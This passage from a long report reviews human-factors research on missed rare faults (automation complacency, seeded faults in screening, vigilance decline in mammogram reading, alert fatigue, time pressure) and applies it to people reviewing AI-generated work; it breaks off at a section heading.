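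Suppose the software leaves two malfunctions uncorrected in ten minutes. Someone who glanced every ten seconds instead of every 30 would make 40 extra glances and catch about 1.3 more malfunctions, or about one for every 30 extra glances. If each glance made the steering noticeably worse, the extra glances might not be worth it, especially for people who had just been told to focus on the steering.

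The original experiment gives some evidence that the extra glances would have been worth making. People in the alternating condition caught far more malfunctions, and Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the groups steered or managed the fuel, so the extra checking seems to have interfered very little with those tasks. Detection was also about the same at the two constant levels, although a sensible person should check more often when there are seven failures to find than when there are two. These results make it likely that at least some people were checking too little, but they don't prove it, because a modest decline in steering could go undetected in groups this small.

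Another answer to Moray and Inagaki is to measure checking directly. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey did this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated process-control system. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and people could look up the readings that would confirm or refute a diagnosis before acting on it. The researchers compared the readings each person looked up with those needed to verify the diagnosis. People checked too little by this measure, and those who later followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked more, but still not everything.

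This answers half of the objection, because it separates careless people from unlucky ones. Someone who looked at all the readings and still got the diagnosis wrong was not complacent. But checking every reading may be more than a person should do. Before calling anyone complacent for skipping some, a researcher still has to say how much harm the aid's mistakes do.

Measuring the checking is also more practical, because it works on sound outputs. To measure its reviewers' catch rate, a company has to wait for faults or add some, but it could record which files a reviewer opened and which tests they ran for every output, much as *Counting the Bandages* counted the items that its AI reviewer looked up. Such records are also closer to a measure of attention than the catch rate is, and Parasuraman and Manzey see attention as central to complacency and automation bias, which they treat as overlapping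 phenomena.

### Giving people the job back for ten minutes

If people monitor badly because the software has taken over the gauges, returning the gauges to them now and then might help. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in the same kind of simulator in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. Participants flew three 30-minute sessions with software handling the gauges. Halfway through, one group monitored the gauges by hand for ten minutes before the software took over again. In another group, only people who had been missing too many failures got the gauges back. A control group kept the software throughout.

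According to an account in Morrison's collection, three groups of non-pilots, 18 people in all, caught only about 35% of the software's failures in the first 40 minutes. Two of the groups then did ten minutes of manual work, after which they averaged about 62%, with little difference between them. The control group caught roughly 30% in the first block after the break, according to another paper in the collection. Pilots also benefited from manual work.

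The improvement faded over the following blocks. The researchers then gave people the gauges back twice, in the middle of the second session and again in the middle of the third, and reported that this made the improvement last longer. But switching very often may worsen performance. In an experiment where software could take over the steering, control switched between person and software three to ten times in 20 minutes, and people performed worse the more often it switched. Those results were preliminary, and performance seemed to suffer less when people decided for themselves when to switch.

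A later attempt to reproduce the benefit failed. Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013), in *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, had 60 people use either the original simulator or a newer version of it, on old or modern screens. All but a control group got the gauges back halfway through. This had no significant effect on monitoring, although which system people used did. The lack of a significant effect doesn't prove there is no benefit, but the original figures came from so few people that the true effect may well be smaller than the jump from 35% to 62%.

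The equivalent for someone who reviews AI output would be to do some of the work without the AI. A teacher who checks an AI's marks could mark ten papers from scratch, with no AI marks to reject, and then go back to checking. So if manual work does restore attention, an employer may be able to keep reviewers careful without needing them to reject any particular share of the AI's output.

The simulator experiments don't quite establish this, because people who took over the gauges also had to handle all the malfunctions. If these came as often as in the 1992 experiment, a participant went from a handful of automation failures in ten minutes to 16 malfunctions, and the pointer returned to the centre after each correct response. This closely resembles the bursts of frequent targets with feedback that increased detection in the bag searches. Either the manual work or the sudden increase in malfunctions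 could have made people more attentive. Researchers could test which it was by giving people manual control of the gauges for ten minutes in which almost nothing goes wrong.

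## Adding known faults to the work: airport screening, probe trials and medical labelling

Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports it learns immediately that it was fake. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe the technique as mainly a way to train screeners and track their performance. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training.

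The false threats may also help screeners find real ones. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that hadn't, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But the airports that adopted it may have differed in other ways, such as training or staffing. The comparison also doesn't show how many false threats a screener should see. Performance data on the system are classified, so outsiders can't easily find out whether anyone varies the insertion rate and studies the results, but laboratory experiments give more detail.

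### Bursts of frequent targets

The bursts that Wolfe's group tested in 2007 were a kind of seeding. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the procedure. People practised on 300 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a weapon. They then searched 1,000 images without feedback, only 2% of which contained a weapon. At ten points the researchers inserted a burst of 40 images, half of them with a weapon, and gave feedback on each answer. After the practice, 220 of the 1,400 images contained a weapon, so the experienced fault rate was about 16%.

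With the bursts, the share of weapons people missed was no higher at 2% prevalence than at 50%. People also raised more false alarms, and d' stayed about the same. So the bursts seem to have made people more willing to say "yes" without making them better at telling weapons from other objects.

Caruso and colleagues attribute this to the timing of the feedback. People got feedback only during the bursts, when weapons were common, so they judged how common weapons were from those bursts. Feedback can therefore help here, even though feedback after every answer tends to make the low-prevalence effect larger.

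Two later studies, of baggage screeners and of specialists who read cervical cancer tests, found that bursts also raised d'. Chen and Howe suggest that bursts improve d' only in tasks where rarity had lowered it. Since rarity had little effect on d' in the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled, an employer probably shouldn't count on this benefit. The effect of a burst also wears off within a few dozen images, so an employer would have to keep repeating the bursts.

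### Scattering the seeds

Becker and colleagues tested whether seeds work just as well when spread through the session. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Each student did one block of 250 displays, 10% of them with a T, and a similar block with 50 extra displays. For about half the students, the extra displays were probes scattered at random, all containing a T. After the student answered each probe, a red circle appeared around the T for three seconds. The other students got their 50 extra displays in a single burst halfway through, with a T in half of them. Students never got feedback on the real displays.

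The probes raised the fault rate that students experienced from 10% to 25%, and the burst raised it to about 17%. Both methods increased the share of real Ts that students caught, with no reliable difference between them. Students also took longer to answer that there was no T, averaging 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8. False alarms stayed below 2.2% throughout, so this time catching more Ts did not seem to bring more false alarms.

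Seeds might help because they come with feedback, or because they give people more targets to find. To find out which, Becker and colleagues had 81 students look for two kinds of target, a T or an O, among Ls and Qs. Each appeared in 10% of the 150 real displays, so 20% had a target. In one of the two blocks, the researchers added 50 probes, 80% of them with the same letter. Only some students got feedback on the probes.

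Across both groups, students caught 68.7% of the real targets without probes and 74.4% with them. The gain did not differ reliably between students who got feedback and those who did not, so seeing more targets seems to be enough to improve detection. The probes doubled the fault rate students experienced, from 20% to 40%, but removed only about a fifth of the misses.

Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, particularly on missed probes. Without it, people miss about 30% of the probes, and a probe that nobody notices can't make targets seem more common. They also note that students in the feedback group caught more targets overall (75.1% against 68.0%). But these averages include the block without probes, where nobody got feedback, and the group's lead was not reliably larger in the block with probes, so the students in that group may just have been better at the task.

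### Faults unlike the seeds

Reviewers of AI output have to find many kinds of fault, and seeds may help them find only some. In another experiment with Ts and Os, Becker and colleagues varied how many of the 50 probes contained each letter. The table gives the change in the hit rate for real targets in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

| Share of probes with this letter | Share of all displays with this letter | Change in hit rate |
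|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5% | −0.16 (not significant) |
| 20% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

When all the probes contained a T, students got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. The share of displays with any target had doubled from 20% to 40%, but Os made up a slightly smaller share of everything the students saw. The overall rate of faults that reviewers see can therefore be misleading.

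The table shows no sign of a minimum number of probes below which they do nothing. Even ten matching probes among 200 displays gave a small gain, though it was barely significant, and larger numbers generally gave larger gains. The figure for 50% is probably slightly too favourable, because it combines both letters and so rests on twice as many displays per student, which makes it less noisy.

Becker and colleagues used an eye tracker to see how probes change a search. They showed 32 students displays of 24 items, and 80% of the probes contained the same letter. With probes, the hit rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, although students still looked at about 17 of the 24 items before answering "no". They now looked first at shapes resembling the common probe letter, and the share of targets that their eyes never reached fell from 17.8% to 12.5%.

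If reviewers of AI output respond similarly, someone whose seeds are all wrong dates might check dates first and still stop searching when they usually would. But the students in the other three experiments took longer to answer "no" when there were probes, so seeds may also make people search somewhat more thoroughly.

Seeds don't have to be exact copies of the real faults. In the 2007 bursts, Wolfe's group used different guns and knives from those in the real trials. The same group found that people were better at spotting a rare tool when another tool appeared often. But having to find a water bottle in 44% of images didn't help people spot a gun that appeared in 1%. Becker and colleagues suggest that varied seeds from one category, such as guns, knives and bombs, might improve detection of every weapon, though this needs testing.

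Faults in code or legal drafts are much harder to group. A missing security check and a wrong total are both mistakes in a program, but a reviewer looks for them in different ways. We can't tell from studies of letters and luggage whether seeding one kind of fault would help reviewers catch the other.

### When sound items look faulty

People rarely mistake an L for a T once they have looked at it, so Becker's students had little opportunity to raise false alarms. Chen and Howe used harder material and compared seeding with a safeguard that Breast Screen Victoria, an Australian screening service, already uses. Two radiologists there read each mammogram, and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe proposed having one initial reader instead of two and using the time saved for extra images that always contain a tumour, which they called catch trials.

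The researchers tested this on students with simulated images, of which 4% contained a target and another 4% contained a harmless lookalike. Adding about 71 catch trials for every 100 real images raised the fault rate participants experienced from 4% to 44%. The researchers told participants about the catch trials and their purpose, because a hospital couldn't deceive its radiologists. Under both arrangements, an image counted as positive only if two people judged it positive.

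In the first experiment, Ts stood for tumours and Ls for lookalikes. The odds were about 9 to 1 that catch trials gave a higher hit rate than double screening, 6 to 1 that they gave more false alarms, and only about 3 to 1 that they gave a higher d'. In the second, the tumours were discs with fuzzy edges and the lookalikes had sharp edges. Catch trials again probably raised the hit rate, but false alarms almost tripled, to around 20%, and d' was no better. At that false alarm rate, if 40 of 1,000 images showed tumours, about 190 healthy women would be called back. Chen and Howe decided they could not recommend a clinical trial.

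This is good evidence against replacing a second reader with catch trials when sound and faulty items look alike. It is weaker evidence against seeding in general, because the catch trials were compared with a second reader and probably still helped readers find more targets. Each experiment also had only 14 initial readers, all without medical training.

Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, changed people's expectations without raising the number of targets. Volunteers searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which had a tumour that the researchers had pasted in. After each block, one group read invented feedback that most people miss 20% of cancers and that their own group was missing about 40%. This group missed fewer cancers than people who received no feedback but raised more false alarms, and sensitivity (d') did not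 differ reliably. Another group, which read that it was doing slightly better than average, performed much like the people without feedback.

The researchers then tried to reduce both kinds of mistake. They gave people the same bad news about misses and added that their false alarm rate was about three times the usual one. Misses did not fall significantly, and false alarms rose even though the message should have discouraged them. Each group had only 20 people, so a small drop in misses could have gone undetected, but the results give no evidence that criticism makes people more accurate.

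Self-reports were misleading too. In the first experiment, people who had received the bad news took longest to decide that a mammogram was clear, yet they rated themselves lowest for effort and careful scanning. A manager who asked reviewers how carefully they were checking might therefore draw the wrong conclusion. Lying to reviewers about their results would also be hard to keep up, since they could compare what they had been told.

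One honest appeal did better. Volunteers who read about the harm caused by wrong diagnoses missed fewer cancers than volunteers who read neutral facts about screening, with no detectable rise in false alarms. Signing a pledge to search as well as possible reduced misses in a letter search but not with mammograms. These groups were also small. Each session was short, so we don't know whether an appeal would still work after months in the same job.

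### Labelling blood cells for prize money

Companies that sell labelled data already mix known items into the work to check their labellers. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that used this arrangement on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 contestants judged whether white blood cells were blasts, which are cancerous.

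A third of the images had a known answer and came with feedback. Blasts made up 20% of these images in some contests and 50% in others. The remaining images had no feedback, and 20% of them were blasts in every contest. Contestants therefore saw blasts at an overall rate of either 20% or 30%, while the number of feedback images stayed the same.

When 20% of the feedback images were blasts, individuals missed around 35–40% of the blasts in the other images and wrongly flagged about 10–15% of the healthy cells. When 50% were blasts, they missed fewer blasts and flagged more healthy cells, so the two error rates were much closer. This looks like the change in criterion that Wolfe's group found, but in people doing their usual work outside a laboratory.

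The prize rules may have contributed to the change, along with seeing more blasts. Prizes depended entirely on the feedback images, which contestants couldn't identify in advance. When half of those images were blasts, contestants had the best chance of winning if they judged every cell as if blasts and healthy cells were equally common. If both mistakes count the same, raising the blast rate from 20% to 50% lowers the likelihood ratio needed to call a cell a blast from 4:1 to 1:1. An employer who scored reviewers on seeded faults would create a similar incentive, even unintentionally.

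Epping and colleagues also used the known images to correct people's answers afterwards. Some contestants gave the probability that a cell was a blast, instead of answering yes or no. If p is the stated probability, the corrected probability f follows from

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β.

Here α makes all the answers more or less extreme, and β moves them all up or down. The researchers chose the α and β that best fitted the known answers on the feedback images, then applied the same values to the images without feedback.

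In the contests where 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, correcting each person separately raised the miss rate to about 60% and lowered the false alarm rate to about 3%, probably because the correction took account of how rare blasts were. When only a fifth of cells are blasts, an accurate probability for a doubtful cell will often be below 50%, and the researchers counted anything below 50% as a "no".

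But the averages of nine people's corrected answers were systematically too low. About 75% of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts. A second correction, applied to the averages, fixed most of this and brought misses down to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. When nine people voted yes or no instead, they missed 28% of the blasts. Image classifiers trained on those votes missed 24%, so most of the human bias carried over to them.

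This improvement didn't require people to see faults more often. The method still needed known items, but blasts were no more common among them than in the rest of the work. It also needs several people to judge each item and give probabilities, which would be expensive for ordinary AI output but may be practical for the small share of outputs where a mistake would be very serious.

### Why more votes can mean more misses

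Epping and colleagues reanalysed an earlier laboratory experiment in which students classified the same kind of cells. The students knew the share of blasts before each block and got no feedback. When 10% of cells were blasts, individual students missed 51.1% of them on average, and taking a majority vote of seven students increased misses. When 25% or 50% were blasts, voting reduced misses.

The arithmetic is simple if everyone has the same chance c of catching a fault and their mistakes are independent. Three people catch it by majority vote if all three notice it or exactly two do, which has the probability

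c³ + 3c²(1 − c).

The majority's catch rate is higher than c when c is above one half, and lower when c is below one half. At 10% prevalence, c was 48.9%, so the formula gives 48.4% for three voters and just under 48% for seven.

Those are small losses, but faults also differ in how hard they are to see. If 80% of people miss a particular fault, a majority vote of seven people will miss it about 97% of the time. If only 20% miss it, the vote will miss it about 3% of the time. Voting therefore makes the answer most people would give more likely, whether it is right or wrong. When everyone expects faults to be rare, they all lean towards approval, and adding voters won't correct that.

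A company could instead reject an output whenever any one of three reviewers objects. If their mistakes were independent, the share of faults missed would fall from 51% to about 13%, but reviewers who each rejected 5% of sound outputs would together reject about 14%. In practice the three would miss more than 13% of faults, because people tend to overlook the same things. Chen and Howe report that when one searcher in the 2007 experiments missed a target, the second usually did too. Later studies differ on how much a second reader helps.

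### How many seeds it takes

The number of seeds needed to reach a given experienced fault rate follows from the fault rate of the real work. Let p be the share of real outputs that are faulty, and let s be the number of seeded faults added per real output. For each real output, the reviewer then sees 1 + s items, of which p + s are faulty. The experienced fault rate q is

q = (p + s) / (1 + s),

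and solving for s gives

s = (q − p) / (1 − q).

If 1% of real outputs are faulty, adding 10 seeded faults per 100 real outputs raises the fault rate the reviewer experiences to 10% (0.09 / 0.90). Raising it to 50% takes 98 per 100 (0.49 / 0.50), which nearly doubles the reviewer's work. If some of the added items are sound, as in the bursts, reaching the same rate takes more of them. With half the added items faulty, getting from 1% to 10% takes about 23 per 100 instead of 10.

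The predictions below use signal detection theory to show what the reviewer in the earlier example, who has a d' of 2 and treats misses and false rejections as equally bad, might do at each rate with 1,000 real outputs, 10 of them faulty. They assume that seeding changes only the reviewer's criterion, and that the reviewer adopts the criterion that suits the fault rate they experience.

| Experienced fault rate | Seeds added | Real faults caught (of 10) | Sound outputs rejected (of 990) |
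|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 42 | 3.2 | 7 |
| 10% | 100 | 4.6 | 18 |
| 20% | 238 | 6.2 | 45 |
| 50% | 980 | 8.4 | 157 |

The first seeds help the most. When seeds raise the share of faulty items from 1% to 10%, the reviewer catches between three and four more real faults and makes about 17 more false rejections. Going from 10% to 50% takes 880 more seeds, and the reviewer catches about four more real faults but makes about 140 more false rejections. The trade-off would be better if seeds also made the reviewer look harder, as the longer search times in some of Becker's experiments suggest.

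The theory can also be used to choose the rate. Raising the fault rate from 1% to 10% by seeding lowers the likelihood ratio this reviewer requires from 99 to 9, which has the same effect as persuading the reviewer that a miss is 11 times as bad as a false rejection. So 10% is the right rate for the reviewer to experience if a miss really is 11 times as bad and the reviewer doesn't act as though it is. If the two mistakes are equally bad, seeding makes the reviewer's decisions worse.

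People may need more or fewer rejections to stay careful than the theory predicts. In the seeded conditions of these experiments, about 16% to 44% of the items people saw had faults, and the real fault rate was never below 2%. We therefore can't tell from them how well raising the rate from 1% to 5% would work, which is probably an increase an employer could afford.

### Seeds that reviewers can recognise

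Chen and Howe's participants knew that many of the targets were fake and still changed their criterion, so seeding doesn't have to be secret. But the fake targets looked exactly like the real ones, and people had to search every image to find either. On DiagnosUs, too, the images with and without feedback came from the same collection.

Faults planted in AI output could be much easier to recognise. If an employer made all its seeded bugs by deleting a line from working code, reviewers might soon learn to look for a missing line. They could then get excellent scores by rejecting nearly all the seeds, while reading the rest of the code no more carefully than before. Feedback makes this more likely because it identifies each seed after the reviewer has answered. The employer would have to keep making new seeds, which takes skilled work.

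An employer also needs to remove every planted fault that a reviewer approves. A false gun exists only on the airport's screen, but a planted bug becomes a real bug if someone merges the code. Either the approved work has to wait until someone removes the planted faults, or reviewers have to work on copies.

Epping and colleagues recommend keeping separate sets of known items for training and measurement. The training set can contain as many faults as it takes to correct the reviewers' bias, but the measurement set should contain about the same share of faults as the real work. Otherwise, the catch rate is likely to overstate how many faults the same people would catch without the seeds. Even a well-designed set covers only the faults somebody thought to plant, and practice on those may not help reviewers find other kinds, since the students who practised on Ts got no better at finding Os.

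## Reading mammograms in long batches: the effect of repetition

Every seeded fault lengthens the reviewer's queue, which could offset some of the benefit of seeding if people check less well the longer they go on. The classic evidence that they do comes from the Second World War, when British radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more submarines the longer a watch lasted. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

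### Mackworth's clock

Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a test that Mackworth published in 1948. A pointer moved around a blank surface in equal steps, one every second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and the person watching had to report each skip. Some people watched for an hour or two without stopping, while others watched for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

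*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council review, reports that people's detection of skips fell by about 10% after 30 minutes and declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. A half-hour break restored performance fully. Performance also rose sharply when people got a telephone message an hour in, encouraging them to try harder. The message gave them no rest, so tiredness can't be the whole explanation. Many later experiments found the same decline, called the vigilance decrement, which is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

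Skips made up about 1% of the clock pointer's movements, close to the share of women in breast screening who turn out to have cancer. But a skip lasts only a moment, so anyone who glances away misses it. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides, and the reader can slow down or look again. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that when events come faster, people detect fewer signals and their detection declines more steeply, even if the share of signals stays the same. Most reviewers of AI output can take their time, as mammogram readers can, though watching an agent work in real time is closer to watching the clock.

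Psychologists still disagree about what declines. In many experiments people's criterion became stricter and d' stayed the same, perhaps because they were learning how rare the signals were. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, describes a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which signals appeared on between 2% and 36% of trials. Hits and false alarms both tended to fall over time, d' did not change, and the criterion moved more when signals were rarer. Some of what looks like boredom may therefore be the low-prevalence effect. In other experiments, d' did fall. The review also points out that someone who stops looking for a while reports nothing, which is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with a lower d'.

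People who first practise with frequent signals detect more of them later, even after signals have become rare. This older finding is encouraging for seeding.

### A million women's mammograms

In English breast screening, two readers separately judge each woman's mammograms, in batches of about 35 women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether readers' attention fades within a batch. If it does, two readers who follow the same order will both be least attentive for the women at the end. If one reads in the opposite order, each woman should have at least one fairly fresh reader, and the pair should find more cancers. For a year, software at 46 screening centres randomly assigned batches, covering 1,194,147 women, to be read in the same or the opposite order.

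The order made no detectable difference. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. They recalled 4.14% and 4.17% of women, respectively, for further tests. The researchers had hoped to find one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in detection rates runs from −0.02 to 0.04 points, which excludes a gain of that size.

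This result alone doesn't prove that readers stay alert, because reversing the order can't help if both readers overlook the same faint cancers. At most centres the second reader could also look up the first reader's decision, although the result was the same at the 16 centres that hid it. A later analysis of single readers gives more direct evidence. They were about as likely to find a cancer in the 40th woman as in the first, while the share of women they wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. Still, reading 40 women's mammograms takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which is about when detection started to fall in Mackworth's test.

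Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used the same trial's data to study longer sessions in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. Many readers had gone straight from one batch to the next, so the researchers treated successive batches as one session unless there was a gap of at least 20 minutes between them. They also counted cancers found in the three years after screening. As readers examined 200 women's mammograms without a break, the researchers found no significant change in the share of cancers caught. The recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because readers recalled fewer healthy women, and the average reading time fell from 74 seconds to 55.

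These readers rejected 30% fewer mammograms by the end of a long session and caught roughly as many cancers, so on the whole they were getting more accurate. A falling rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers have become careless or need to be interrupted.

"Roughly as many" allows for some decline. The study estimates that the odds of finding a cancer are multiplied by 0.998 with every five additional women (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, that compounds to a fall of about 8% in the odds, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

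### The Norwegian results

Norwegian screening data do show a decline. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists and adjusted for time of day and day of the week.

| Position in the batch | Cancers the reader caught | Healthy women the reader flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% |
| 100th | 86.9% | 4.5% |
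| 200th | 84.8% | 3.8% |
| 300th | 82.4% | 3.2% |

Between the 10th and 200th positions in a batch, the number of cancers radiologists caught fell 10%, from 4.0 to 3.6 per 1,000 readings. That drop is close to the central English estimate, so the two countries may differ less than the studies' conclusions suggest.

On the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, every row of the table gives a d' of about 2.8, so the Norwegian radiologists seem to have become stricter about what they flagged without getting worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. The likelihood ratio they required before flagging a reading roughly doubled, from 1.8 at the 10th position to 3.6 at the 300th. About one reading in 200 involved a cancer, so by the rule for setting a criterion, they began as if a missed cancer were about 110 times as bad as a false flag and ended as if it were about 60 times as bad.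 Whether they had become complacent depends on which figure is closer to the true ratio. In Norway a flag leads first to a discussion between radiologists, which is a small burden, and this favours the more lenient criterion they started with.

The Norwegian catch rates are probably too high at every point in the batch, because they leave out cancers that both readers missed. Radiologists could also search and sort the mammograms, so those at the end of a batch may have differed from those at the start. The English researchers could check for this because some readers went through the same batches in reverse order. Recall rates and reading times fell as the batch went on, whichever order it was read in.

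### Fatigue, habituation and practice

Someone who has just judged 200 mammograms is more tired than at the start, more used to seeing mammograms, and more practiced. Fatigue should make it harder to tell cancer from healthy tissue, and rest should reverse this effect. Habituation, a weakening response to something repeated, should fade when the material changes, even if the person doesn't rest. Practice should make people faster and more accurate, though a long break may undo some of the gain.

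The English results look most like practice combined with a stricter criterion. After a break of at least eight hours, readers began by recalling about 5% of women, compared with 4.7% when the analysis also counted breaks as short as 20 minutes. Their false alarms were therefore most common at the start of the working day, when they should have been freshest. But practice may have hidden some fatigue, because the two have opposite effects on accuracy and the study could measure only their combined effect.

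Fatigue does seem to increase errors over a long enough day. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. About 2% of their reports from the last two hours had serious discrepancies with the final reading, compared with 1% earlier. Breast screeners can usually stop before they get that tired.

Control over the pace may also protect people. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a study of 22 airport baggage screeners, some of whom worked the usual 20 minutes while others could continue for up to an hour. The two groups caught about the same share of simulated threats. Detection declined little over time when bags came at a low or medium rate, but it did decline when they came quickly. An employer who wants careful review of AI output may therefore do better to let reviewers choose when to stop than to impose a break every 20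 minutes, provided items don't arrive too quickly.

### When the same alert comes back

Unlike mammogram readers, who see a different woman's scan each time, some reviewers have to answer the same question about the same case repeatedly. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. Over three and a half years, their software issued about 1.3 million reminders, such as that a patient was due a vaccine. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats for the same patient in the same year. The typical clinician accepted 19% of all the reminders they received.

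Clinicians were 10% less likely to accept a reminder for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of their reminders that were repeats. Each additional reminder per visit lowered acceptance by 30%. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no detectable difference, so the volume of work doesn't seem to explain the low acceptance.

Acceptance is a poor measure of care, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict the mammography results. A clinician who has already decided that a patient shouldn't have a vaccine is right to dismiss the second reminder. Ancker and colleagues had more than a million alerts and could not check which ones were useful, so we can't tell from their study how many dismissals were mistakes. The cause may also run the other way, since clinicians who ignore reminders will get more repeats if each reminder returns until somebody acts on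 it.

If clinicians had simply become habituated, they should also have accepted new reminders less often over time, but Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders among 46 clinicians and found no such decline. They cite another study in which doctors' response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so the evidence is mixed. A rising approval rate for AI-written code is also ambiguous, because the developers may be paying less attention or the code may have improved.

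An AI agent that keeps asking permission for the same harmless command is like the reminder system. The reviewer has already answered the question, so showing fewer repeats would probably help more than adding faulty requests.

### Screening with AI triage

AI triage sorts mammograms by risk, so it changes both how many a reader sees and how many of those show cancer. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, software sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. It also gave the radiologists decision support. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

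Suppose that 6 of 1,000 women have a visible cancer, and that the software places 5 of them among the 100 women at highest risk. With two readers for everyone, 12 of 2,000 readings involve a cancer, or 0.6%. If triage gives a second reader only to the 100 high-risk women, 11 of 1,100 readings involve a cancer, or 1%. But a reader who knows the risk scores can tell the two groups apart. Cancer is present in 5% of the high-risk group and only about 0.1% of the rest, where the low-prevalence effect could be severe.

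HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that in the final MASAI results, screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. The 80.5% is the combined result of the software and the radiologists. The radiologists in the AI group had fewer mammograms to read, a larger share of those showed cancer, and they had the software's advice, so we can't infer from the combined figure whether their own catch rate rose or fell.

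Modelling has the same limitation. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), the GEMINI study, estimates that triage would cut the reading workload by 37% to 44%. But a model built on radiologists' decisions in routine screening can't show whether they would read differently if the list were shorter and had a higher proportion of cancers.

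*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study published in 2025, describes software that labelled low-risk examinations as normal and warned radiologists when they were about to pass an examination it had rated highly suspicious. The radiologists saw 2,233 of these warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

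The software also assessed the control group's examinations, so the ones it rated "normal" can be compared across the two groups for signs of complacency. Radiologists in both groups sent about 5% of these examinations for further discussion, so those who had the software's help did not automatically accept its rating. But they found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 of these examinations, compared with 2.3 in the control group. They may have looked less carefully, but the comparison rests on 45 cancers. The groups also differed in that the software rated 59% of examinations normal in the AI group and 53% in the control group, which the study attributes to a bias in how the radiologists did their reading.

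## Deciding against the clock with automated advice: the effect of time pressure

AI produces work faster than reviewers can check it, so they often can't slow down for a difficult item the way breast screeners usually can for a difficult mammogram.

Suppose a reviewer receives 240 outputs in an eight-hour day, which leaves two minutes for each. If a proper check takes six minutes, the reviewer has time for only 80 and must approve the other 160 unread. If faults are spread evenly through the queue, at best a third of the faulty outputs get a full check.

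The reviewer could instead spend two minutes on every output. This works better if a two-minute look catches more than a third of the faults that a full check would. It might for wrong dates, but not for bugs that appear only when the reviewer runs the tests at the end. As a compromise, the reviewer could give every output one minute, which takes four hours, and use the other four hours to finish checking the 48 most suspicious. This works better than 80 full checks chosen at random if those 48 include more than a third of the faulty outputs.

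Seeded faults and required rejections both take up some of this time. If 1% of the outputs are faulty, it takes 24 seeded faults to raise the fault rate reviewers encounter to 10%. About 7 of the 80 full checks would then go to seeded faults, leaving 73 for real outputs. If explaining a rejection takes ten minutes, a reviewer who is behind has another reason to approve, and requiring reviewers to reject 5% of the outputs takes up two hours of the day.

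### Looking at less

Time pressure can reduce how much of an item people inspect. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured this with 45 volunteers who searched X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a gun or a knife. They could see only about a sixteenth of each image at a time, through a window they moved with the mouse. One group had five seconds per bag and the other had ten. For half of the bags, an automated aid first indicated whether the bag contained a weapon. The aid was right 85% of the time. In every 60 bags, it missed one weapon and flagged eight safe bags.

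People given five seconds were worse at detecting weapons and uncovered less of the images that had no weapon. A person can stop searching after finding a weapon, but has to look everywhere to clear a bag properly. Time pressure is therefore likely to reduce the checking needed to approve something more than the checking needed to reject it.

If the time ran out before someone answered, the bag counted as safe. Some weapons may therefore have been missed because people hadn't finished searching. Review software that approves any output nobody objects to in time would also count unfinished reviews as approvals.

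### Leaning on the advice

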